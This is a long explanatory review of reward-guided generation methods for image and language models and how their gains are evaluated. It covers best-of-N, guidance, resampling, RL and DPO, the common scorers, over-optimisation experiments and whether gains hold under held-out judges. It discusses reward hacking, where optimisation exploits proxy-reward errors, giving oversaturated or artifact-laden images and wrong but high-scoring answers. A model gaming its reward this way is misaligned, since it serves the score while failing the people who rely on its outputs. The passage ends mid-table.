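# Fair comparison of reward-guided generation methods: equal compute and independent judges

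## What does reward-guided generation do, and how do papers score it?

Reward-guided generation methods steer an image or language model toward outputs that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Generators learn to imitate their training data, so they don't always give people what they ask for. Image generators, for example, often get the number or colour of objects wrong or produce blurry pictures. The reward model's score is usually a prediction of how much people would like an output, and papers mostly report success as a higher score.

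### How the generators work

Most of the image generators in this literature are diffusion models. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic idea. Training gradually adds noise to real images, and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure random noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. The network also takes the text prompt as input. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, does this on a compressed version of the image, which takes less compute than working on pixels.

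Flow-matching models such as FLUX.1 are similar to diffusion models. Their network learns a velocity, and the sampler follows it in small steps from noise to a finished image. Both kinds of model commonly take a few dozen passes through the network to generate one image.

At any step the network also predicts the finished image, so a reward model can score that prediction before generation ends. Early predictions are poor. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, scored the predictions along a 40-step run and found them uniformly bad up to step 15. The scores distinguished good images from bad ones only after about step 30.

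A standard language model writes from left to right. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, samples one, appends it and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The probability of a diffusion model's output is harder to compute, so methods developed for language models had to be reworked for images.

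### The common target

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard account of such choices, the chance that people prefer A to B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the reward. Training adjusts r until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. A reward gap of 1 then means a 73% chance of preference and a gap of 0 means a coin toss. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

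Given a reward, many methods aim at the same thing. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, define reward-guided generation as sampling from the reward-tilted distribution, which is proportional to

p(x) exp(λr(x)).

Here p(x) is the probability that the unmodified base model produces output x, and λ sets how strongly the reward counts. If the base model is equally likely to draw two images whose rewards differ by one point, they stay equally likely at λ = 0. The higher-reward image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1 and about 20 times as likely at λ = 3. As λ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring outputs that the base model can produce. According to *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), a strong tilt risks a collapse in variety and reward hacking, while a weak one stays near the base model and gains less.

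The size of λ can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering raised the average ImageReward score by about half a point, while with HPSv2 as the reward, the average HPSv2 score rose from 0.263 to 0.276. At λ = 1, a reward gap of 0.013 changes the odds by about 1%.

The formula also answers an optimisation problem. Suppose a steered model q should earn a high average reward but pays a penalty for drifting from the base model. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, supplies the penalty:

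maximise E[r(x)] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p).

This objective can be rearranged as a constant minus (1/λ) times the KL divergence between q and the tilted distribution, so it is largest when the two are equal. Methods as different as guided sampling and reinforcement learning can therefore share this target, as *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) explains. Practical methods rely on approximations, so they may not reach it.

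### The families of methods

Best-of-N is the simplest method and the usual baseline. It draws N independent outputs from the unchanged model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. It works with any generator and any scorer. But it uses the reward only after generation is finished, so finding a rare high-reward image can take a very large N, as Kim and colleagues point out.

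At each denoising step, gradient guidance computes which small change to the half-made image would raise the reward and adjusts the image in that direction. The exact adjustment depends on an average of exp(λr) over every finished image that the half-made one could still become, which generally can't be computed. A common shortcut is to score the network's single guess at the finished image instead. In *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe this shortcut as biased. Gradient guidance also needs a reward with a usable gradient.

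Resampling methods, which include sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) and Feynman-Kac steering, generate a group of images in parallel. At intervals they score a guess at each finished image, copy the high-scoring candidates and drop the low-scoring ones. The sampler must keep adding fresh noise so that the copies diverge. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) notes that with a deterministic sampler the copies come out identical, which wastes compute. Even with fresh noise, repeated copying can leave the whole group descended from one candidate.

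Tree search treats denoising paths as branches and explores them either level by level or one deep path at a time; *Flash-BoN* (2026) describes both. Some versions can also return to an earlier, noisier step and try again. Best-of-N and Feynman-Kac steering never go back, according to *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (2026).

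Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights. Each denoising step (or each token) counts as an action, the reward is computed once the output is complete, and training makes the actions behind high-reward outputs more likely. A KL penalty often keeps the model close to its starting point. If the reward is differentiable, training can backpropagate its gradient into the network instead of relying on trial and error, as Xu and colleagues did. Most of the extra compute goes into training, and generating each image afterwards can take the same compute as before.

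Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on the human comparisons themselves. It starts from the tilted distribution and solves for the reward, which gives

r(x) = (1/λ) log(q(x)/p(x)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because the formula uses only differences between rewards. This leaves a training loss that depends only on the model, its starting point and the pairs that people judged.

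### The scorers

A handful of scorers turn up again and again in the image papers. They differ a good deal in what they learned from.

- CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built it to judge captions. It compares the image and the text inside CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million image-caption pairs off the web, and it contains no human preference data.
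- Aesthetic Score predicts how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted a simple linear model on top of CLIP, using 176,000 ratings of AI-made images, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 rated photographs. It never sees the prompt, as *ReNO* (2024) notes, so a beautiful picture of the wrong thing can score well.
- ImageReward, from Xu and colleagues, adapts BLIP, another image-and-text network. Its training data come from 136,892 compared pairs of images for 8,878 user-written prompts, with annotators recruited through a data annotation company.
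- PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained on 583,747 choices. The 4,375 people who made them were using a free web app to generate images from their own prompts.
- HPSv2 is also CLIP with further training on human choices. Its dataset holds 798,000 choices over 434,000 images, nearly all the work of image generators or else low-quality photographs, a gap that *HPSv3* (2025) set out to fill with good ones.
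- GenEval is a benchmark with its own 553 prompts, such as "a photo of a [COLOR] [OBJECT]". Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, check each image with an object detector that learned from MS COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and use CLIP to check colours. An image passes or fails. The verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, against 88% between the annotators themselves.
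- Language models used as judges read a prompt and either grade one answer or choose between two. They learned from general text, often with human feedback on top, and need no special training for the job. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but also that judges can be swayed by the order and length of the answers. Versions that accept pictures now judge images too: *MDMR-Bench* (2026) uses Gemini-3-Pro and repeats the scoring with GPT-5.4 as a check.

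CLIP sits somewhere inside five of these seven.

None of the preference models is especially accurate on single pairs. ImageReward picked the image that people preferred in 65.1% of its test comparisons, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65.3%). PickScore reached 70.5% on its own test, where random guessing scores 56.8% because ties get partial credit. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman because their human experts scored 68.0%. But those experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what strangers preferred without knowing their intentions.

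GenEval has a different problem because generators now score near its maximum. *EPIC* (2026) calls the benchmark substantially saturated. GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 EPIC images that GenEval had failed and passed 190 of them.

### Anatomy of a results table

Kim and colleagues' paper contains a good specimen of the usual table. Their method, BoNG, denoises several images together. At chosen steps it finds the one whose guessed ending scores best and pulls the others toward it. Rows pair a base model with a method, columns hold scores, and bold type marks the winner. These are two of the twelve blocks, both for N = 4:

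| Base model | Method | ImageReward | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, 100 steps | Best-of-N | 0.742 | 0.284 | 0.525 |
| | SMC | 0.826 | 0.286 | 0.529 |
| | BoNG | **0.894** | **0.286** | **0.555** |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 50 steps | Best-of-N | 1.140 | 0.289 | **0.613** |
| | SMC | 1.093 | 0.289 | 0.612 |
| | BoNG | **1.149** | **0.292** | 0.606 |

Readers cannot tell from the numbers alone which score the methods optimised, how much compute each result took, how the variety of outputs changed, or how certain the differences between methods are.

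Here the optimised reward is ImageReward. The caption indicates this, but the column itself isn't marked, and the paper's headline result, that BoNG comes first in 29 of 36 comparisons, counts all three metrics equally. BoNG comes first in 11 of 12 comparisons on ImageReward, 12 of 12 on CLIPScore (including three ties) and 6 of 12 on GenEval. On the larger base model, Stable Diffusion XL, it wins only one of six GenEval comparisons. A gain on the optimised reward is weak evidence by itself because of over-optimisation, where a method keeps raising the score after true quality has stopped improving. A column's name also doesn't show whether its score was the one optimised. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists training methods that use Aesthetic Score, PickScore and even GenEval as the reward. *ProxySearch* (2026) presents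 its results more clearly, with a separate panel for each optimised score and three other scorers held out.

The table above omits cost, though N fixes the number of images. Kim and colleagues report cost in a second table. Generating four images on one GPU took 7.1 seconds without guidance, 8.1 with BoNG and 58.4 with a gradient-guidance method. Cost can also be measured in generator runs or reward-model calls, and the ranking of methods can depend on which measure is used.

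These columns don't measure variety. Each one averages the scores of individual images, so a method that produced almost the same image from every random start could keep its rank in all three. Kim and colleagues plot reward against diversity separately, and BoNG does better than SMC on that plot.

The table has no error bars either. In the lower block, plain best-of-N leads BoNG on GenEval by 0.613 to 0.606. With one returned image per prompt, that gap is about four prompts out of 553, and a new set of random seeds could easily change the results on that many.

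## Why does the optimised reward overstate the real gain?

Every reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others. Best-of-N returns the output with the highest reward, so it favours overrated outputs as well as good ones, and the increase in average reward includes scoring errors as well as real improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

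### How selection inflates the score

Suppose the quality Q of the base model's outputs has mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is R = Q + e, where the error e has mean 0 and variance s². A second judge scores the same outputs as J = Q + f. The two errors have covariance c, which is positive when the judge tends to overrate the same outputs as the reward model does. Neither error depends on quality, and all the variables are jointly normal.

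R has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the best of N draws has an average reward of m√(1 + s²), where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. The regression formula for normal variables leads from the winner's reward to its quality:

E[Q | R] = R × Cov(Q, R) / Var(R) = R / (1 + s²).

For J, the covariance with R is 1 + c instead of 1. Putting in the winner's average reward gives the gains over one ordinary draw:

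- the reward R rises by m√(1 + s²);
- true quality Q rises by m/√(1 + s²);
- the second judge's score J rises by m(1 + c)/√(1 + s²).

With s² = 1 and c = 0.5, the gains are:

| N | m | Gain in R | Gain in Q | Gain in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.44 |

At N = 16 the reward rises by 2.50 and quality by 1.25, so half of the apparent gain is error. This happens even though the reward model, with s² = 1, picks the better of two random outputs 75% of the time.

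The real share of the gain is 1/(1 + s²), which is 80% when s² is 0.25 and 20% when s² is 4. We can't calculate the inflation from the reward scores alone, because we also need to know the error. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation of R doesn't help, because the result is m whatever the error. Even a reward model that produced pure noise would show a gain of 1.77 standard deviations at N = 16.

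A second judge helps only if its errors differ from those of the optimised reward. Here J rises by 1.87, about 50% more than the 1.25 rise in true quality, because J also overrates some of the outputs that were selected because the reward overrated them. If c were zero, J would rise by 1.25 on average, however noisy it was. Using more prompts averages out a judge's independent noise, but not the errors it shares with the reward. Most popular image scorers use CLIP, so it is not safe to assume that c is zero.

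Methods that aim at the reward-tilted distribution have the same problem. In the normal model, weighting outputs by exp(λR) raises the average of R by λ(1 + s²), of Q by λ, and of J by λ(1 + c). These gains are in the same ratios as for best-of-N.

### The gold-reward experiments

The gain in Q grows with m, and m grows with N, so in this model more selection always improves quality, though by less and less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that this does not always hold for real reward models.

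Measuring true quality takes a very large number of human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, keeping 10% of the pairs for testing. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score defines true quality in this experiment, so they could measure true quality as often as they liked.

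They plotted the gold score against the distance from the base model, as measured by KL divergence. For best-of-N there is a simple formula. Give each output a percentile u by its reward. An ordinary draw is equally likely to have any percentile between 0 and 1, while the winner of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the winners:

log N + (N − 1) × E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N.

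This comes to 0.64 at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. It grows very slowly and depends only on N, so it doesn't measure how good the reward is.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. In its example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the better one almost every time, and the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that N draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. This is usually true of images and long texts, but the formula can be far off for one-word answers.

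Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the height of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

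With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the real gain from best-of-N peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. By N = 60,000 the real gain has dropped to 0.66, even though the proxy's score has kept rising.

The normal model would give almost a straight line on this plot. For N between 4 and 1,000, m is about 1.3 times d, so quality would rise nearly in proportion to d, with β close to zero. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α to ordinary noise in the proxy, and the bend to something else.

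Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they later ran the experiment up to N = 60,000.

One of their sample questions, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, shows this failure. Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for individual questions are erratic, though. At N = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

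Several of the other results matter for comparing methods:

- Larger proxies had a smaller β, so more optimisation was safe. Proxies that learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a given score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.
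- Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score available at a given KL divergence, although the authors warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Because the gold model is itself a reward model, the experiments capture the difference between a proxy and its labels, but not between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

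Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M, the number of comparisons that a proxy learned from, between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This peak score grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that range of M. The fit was very good (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy without label noise), though log M fitted almost equally well there, at 0.990.

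They also prove a ceiling for a simplified case in which the qualities of different outputs are independent and normal. If quality has standard deviation σ and the KL divergence is K, the gain can't exceed σ√(2K). At N = 16 and σ = 1 the ceiling is 1.92, and perfect selection achieves 1.77. A second ceiling grows with √(log M), so beyond some point moving further from the base model can't help without more comparisons. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved the √K ceiling for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

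### Why quality can fall

Ceilings can explain a plateau, but neither they nor the normal model can explain a decline. Gao and colleagues concluded from their own version of the normal model that some other kind of error must be involved. There are two main candidates for this error.

The first is a heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality. If the error has light tails and quality has no upper limit, demanding an ever higher reward raises average quality without limit. If the error has much heavier tails than quality, average quality returns to the base model's level, because an extremely high reward is almost always the result of an extremely large error.

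However, heavy-tailed errors alone can't push average quality below the base model's, because as long as the error is independent of quality, a better output is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. If best-of-N does worse on average than a single draw, the reward model must be making its large positive errors on bad outputs in particular.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice. They scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the open reward model Starling 7B, and the rewards were close to normally distributed. They think the decline that Gao and colleagues found came from errors that depend on quality. This is plausible, but a test of one reward model can't rule out heavy tails in others.

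The second possible cause is systematic error on unusual outputs. A reward model learns from a limited range of examples, and its errors may be harmless within that range but large outside it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Strong optimisation finds these overlong answers, which ordinary sampling rarely produces.

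Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, built an artificial case simple enough to check by hand. The base model has 24 possible outputs. It produces one of 16 good outputs 96% of the time, and these succeed with a probability between 0.55 and 0.85. The other eight are bad and succeed with a probability between 0.05 and 0.25. The reward model's score is the output's probability of success, plus 0.65 if the output is bad. The highest-scoring bad output therefore gets 0.90, although it succeeds only a quarter of the time, while the best good output gets 0.85.

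A single draw succeeds 68% of the time. The best of 8 draws succeeds 75% of the time, because 8 draws usually contain no bad output and the reward ranks the good ones correctly. But 256 draws almost always contain a bad output with an inflated score, so the success rate falls to 29%. The average reward rises throughout. An evaluation that stopped at 8 draws would not detect the drop in success rate.

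Khalaf and colleagues list four ways quality can change as optimisation gets stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and later recover. They derive conditions under which quality changes direction at most once, which makes the best N easier to find.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gap between proxy and gold rewards depends on the mean squared error between them and on the strength of the KL penalty, with a weaker penalty allowing a larger gap. The proof assumes that proxies are right on average, so it does not cover the systematic errors that cause the problem in the artificial case.

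### Methods without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem. Its implicit reward still comes from a limited set of comparisons, so it can be wrong about outputs unlike those in the data.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. With a weak penalty, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined most, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or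 no decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, d(α − β log d), fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the fit doesn't strongly support that exact formula. GPT-4's verdicts are also an imperfect measure of quality, and its known preference for longer answers could affect the curves. The decline is still informative because GPT-4 took no part in the training.

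Nobody could have detected this from the training statistics either. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately a model's implicit reward ranked pairs and how good the model's summaries were.

### Finding the best N without trusting the reward

Mathematics problems with known answers offer a cleaner test, because correctness can be checked without a second model. Schweisthal and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They drew 512 responses to each of 1,319 test questions from three language models and checked every final answer. They then selected responses with two reward models, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) and Skywork (1.7 billion).

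With OASST, the average reward of the selected responses kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The change in accuracy between one sample and the best of 256, in percentage points, was:

| Language model | Selected by OASST | Selected by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

Each row has the same language model, questions and N, so the amount of optimisation is the same in both columns and the whole difference comes from the reward model. For Qwen, the best N with OASST was 1, and any selection made the answers worse. The argument about independent errors implies that OASST must have given some of its highest scores to wrong answers in particular. Skywork was still useful at N = 256, so over-optimisation isn't inevitable at any given N.

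These curves could be drawn because all the responses had been checked. A company with a deployed model usually has only one logged response per prompt, with a user's rating or some other feedback on it. Schweisthal and colleagues' estimator, BoN-DR, uses such a log to predict how well best-of-N would have done.

The first part of the method is a weight for each logged response. Let F be the share of the base model's responses to that prompt that score no higher than the logged one. If there are no ties, best-of-N is

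N × F^(N−1)

times as likely as the base model to return that response. At N = 16, a response in the middle of the ranking gets a weight of 0.0005, one at the 95th percentile gets 7.4 and the very best gets 16. Multiplying the feedback on each logged response by its weight and averaging over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-N's quality. To estimate the weights, one only has to draw more responses to the same prompts and score them with the reward model. Nobody has to rate these extra responses, and the method doesn't need the probabilities that the language model gave to its text, which many commercial services don't reveal.

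Weighting becomes unreliable when N is large, because only a few logged responses rank high enough to count. At N = 256, the 3,973 logged prompts carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. The second part of the method therefore uses a model that predicts the feedback. For each prompt, the estimate is

(average predicted feedback for best-of-N winners) + weight × (actual feedback − predicted feedback).

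The first term averages over every set of N that the extra responses contain, using a counting formula instead of going through the sets one by one. The second term uses the logged response to correct the prediction. If the predictions are too high for the winners, the correction lowers the estimate by the same amount on average. A bad predictor therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

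On GSM8K at N = 256, the predictions alone, without the correction, gave 95% confidence intervals that never contained the true accuracy for any of the six pairs of language model and reward model. Weighting alone gave intervals that contained the true accuracy 92% to 95% of the time, but they were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as BoN-DR's. BoN-DR's intervals were too narrow at this N and contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time.

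Choosing the N with the highest estimate carries the same risk as choosing the output with the highest reward, because the highest value may be an overestimate. With Qwen and OASST, this rule picked an N that lowered accuracy in 73% of repeated trials. A more cautious rule accepts an N above 1 only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the improvement is above zero. This cut the share of harmful choices to 14%, but with Gemma and Skywork, where selection really worked, the cautious rule gained 20.6 points instead of 22.9.

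## Do reported gains hold under a score that was not optimised?

A gain on the optimised reward transfers if it also appears under a held-out judge, which is an automatic or human scorer not used in training, guidance, selection or tuning. Some published gains hold under every held-out judge that researchers have tried. Others shrink or become losses, and sometimes the same model improves under one held-out judge and gets worse under another.

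### Selecting images with one scorer and measuring with others

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, selected images from FLUX.1-dev with one scorer and measured the selected images with several others. They used the 200 varied prompts in DrawBench and returned one image for each. Their simplest search, best-of-N, ran the generator network 2,880 times at 30 runs per image, so N was 96. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, also graded the images from 0 to 100 and took no part in the selection.

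| Scorer used to select | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | **6.38** | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | **0.82** | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | **1.58** | 87.09 |
| All three | **6.06** | **0.77** | **1.41** | 88.18 |

Bold marks the scores used for selection. Selecting on Aesthetic Score raised it from 5.79 to 6.38, but CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting on CLIPScore lowered Aesthetic Score. Ma and colleagues suspect that Aesthetic Score favours stylised images that stray from the prompt, while CLIPScore favours a close match to the text over visual quality.

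Selecting on ImageReward raised every score in the table, but Aesthetic Score rose by only 0.02. That gain disappeared under the paper's other two search algorithms. Aesthetic Score stayed at 5.79 with the algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to the starting noise, and fell to 5.76 with the one that branches partway through denoising.

Selecting on ImageReward raises the ImageReward score by 0.61. Selecting on CLIPScore raises it by 0.25, or 41% as much, and selecting on Aesthetic Score raises it by 0.02, or 3% as much. CLIPScore and ImageReward clearly overlap a lot, but the table can't show whether they both track real quality or share the same errors.

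Gemini's grade rose in every row, by between 1.8 and 3.9 points, even where another scorer's score fell. On this evidence, all four selection rules improved the images overall. But Ma and colleagues use Gemini as a stand-in for human preference, so the conclusion depends on how well its grades match people's. The highest grade came from averaging each candidate's ranks under the three scorers. Because that rule uses all three to select images, Gemini's grade is the only held-out score in its row.

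Each unselected image took 30 network runs, while the search took 2,880. The table therefore tests whether the gains hold under a score that was not optimised, but not whether the search was a good use of compute.

The results look different on T2I-CompBench, which uses 1,800 prompts to test whether colours, shapes, textures, positions, counts and complex scenes come out as requested. The search used 1,920 network runs, enough to generate 64 images. Selecting on Aesthetic Score lowered accuracy in five of the six categories, and texture fell most, from 0.629 to 0.583. Selecting on ImageReward raised accuracy in all six and took texture to 0.736. It also beat the three-scorer combination in every category, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the combination's Aesthetic Score component. So the best selection rule under Gemini was not the best for accuracy. The benchmark may favour ImageReward,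 however, because ImageReward adapts BLIP and the benchmark checks colour, shape and texture with another BLIP model.

A further experiment can't show whether gains carry over to a score that wasn't optimised, because all three scores in its table were also used to select the images. Ma and colleagues searched with a version of Stable Diffusion XL that DPO had already tuned on the Pick-a-Pic data, and PickScore, one of the three, rose from 22.54 to 23.54.

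### Training an image generator on one reward

Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, so it can only return images that the base model would occasionally make anyway, whereas training has no such limit. Ma and colleagues similarly say that their side effects were small because selection doesn't change the model's weights, while long fine-tuning on Aesthetic Score or CLIPScore can collapse a model onto a single high-scoring style.

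Hong and colleagues tracked what happens during training. They took Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, and ran about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a different reward in each run:

- HPS, the preference scorer from the HPSv2 work;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects;
- ORM, a multimodal language model with extra training to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
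- HPS and the detector together.

The 1-billion-parameter version was tracked on eight scores throughout training. Runs mostly improved on scores similar to their own reward. The detector and ORM runs got worse on HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA, which measures image quality. The HPS run improved on HPS and Aesthetic Score but got worse at including the right objects and matching the prompt, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which no run used as a reward, did not rise steadily in any run. Combining HPS with the detector gave smaller and steadier gains on scores similar to each.

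The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, and training on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes built around the requested object. Every run also produced structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the rewards could detect such errors. They collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one with visible artifacts and one without. They then measured how often each scorer preferred the clean image, counting a tie as half.

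| Scorer | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 92 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 7 |

With 202 pairs, guessing would usually give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57. HPS is therefore no better than guessing on this test, and Aesthetic Score tends slightly to score the damaged images higher. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, but it was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where the scores differed.

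This does not mean that the training failed. Hong and colleagues also evaluated the models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores each image. Consistency with the prompt makes up 70% of the total score, realism 20% and aesthetics 10%.

| Training reward | WISE score, 1B model | WISE score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.469 |
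| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.516 |

Every reward helped the small model, including HPS, which can't detect artifacts. With the larger model, HPS alone lowered the total score. The aesthetic score rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. Perhaps the small model made many gross errors that any of these rewards could help correct, while the larger model's remaining errors were ones that HPS misses. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

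The detector run's results conflict even on aesthetic quality alone. The small model's Aesthetic Score fell as it trained on the detector, but on WISE, GPT-4o scored the model from the same run higher on aesthetics than the original model, 0.440 against 0.379. The two evaluations used different prompts and different judges, so either difference could explain the conflict.

Hong and colleagues also built a reward for the missing quality. They used about 200 example images to find a good prompt for asking a vision-language model whether an image contains artifacts. This scorer reached 0.80 on the pairs test. Adding it to HPS for the 7-billion-parameter model raised realism from 0.475 to 0.661 and the WISE total from 0.451 to 0.488, which is above the untrained model's total, but the aesthetic mark fell from 0.653 to 0.582.

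### Rewards with a checkable rule

A reward can also check a plain fact, such as whether the letters in an image spell the requested words. A model can't easily score well on such a reward with the wrong letters, but the reward measures nothing else about the image. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text accuracy with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each output with others for the same prompt. After 600 steps, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but the GenEval score had fallen from 0.63 to 0.52, ImageReward from 0.83 to 0.61 and HPSv3 from 9.70 to 8.11. The images had also become noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

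Standard GRPO divides the differences within each group by their spread, which exaggerates tiny differences when all the images score about the same. Leaving out this step helped a little. Adding a KL penalty helped much more:

| Training for 600 steps | Text accuracy (reward) | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
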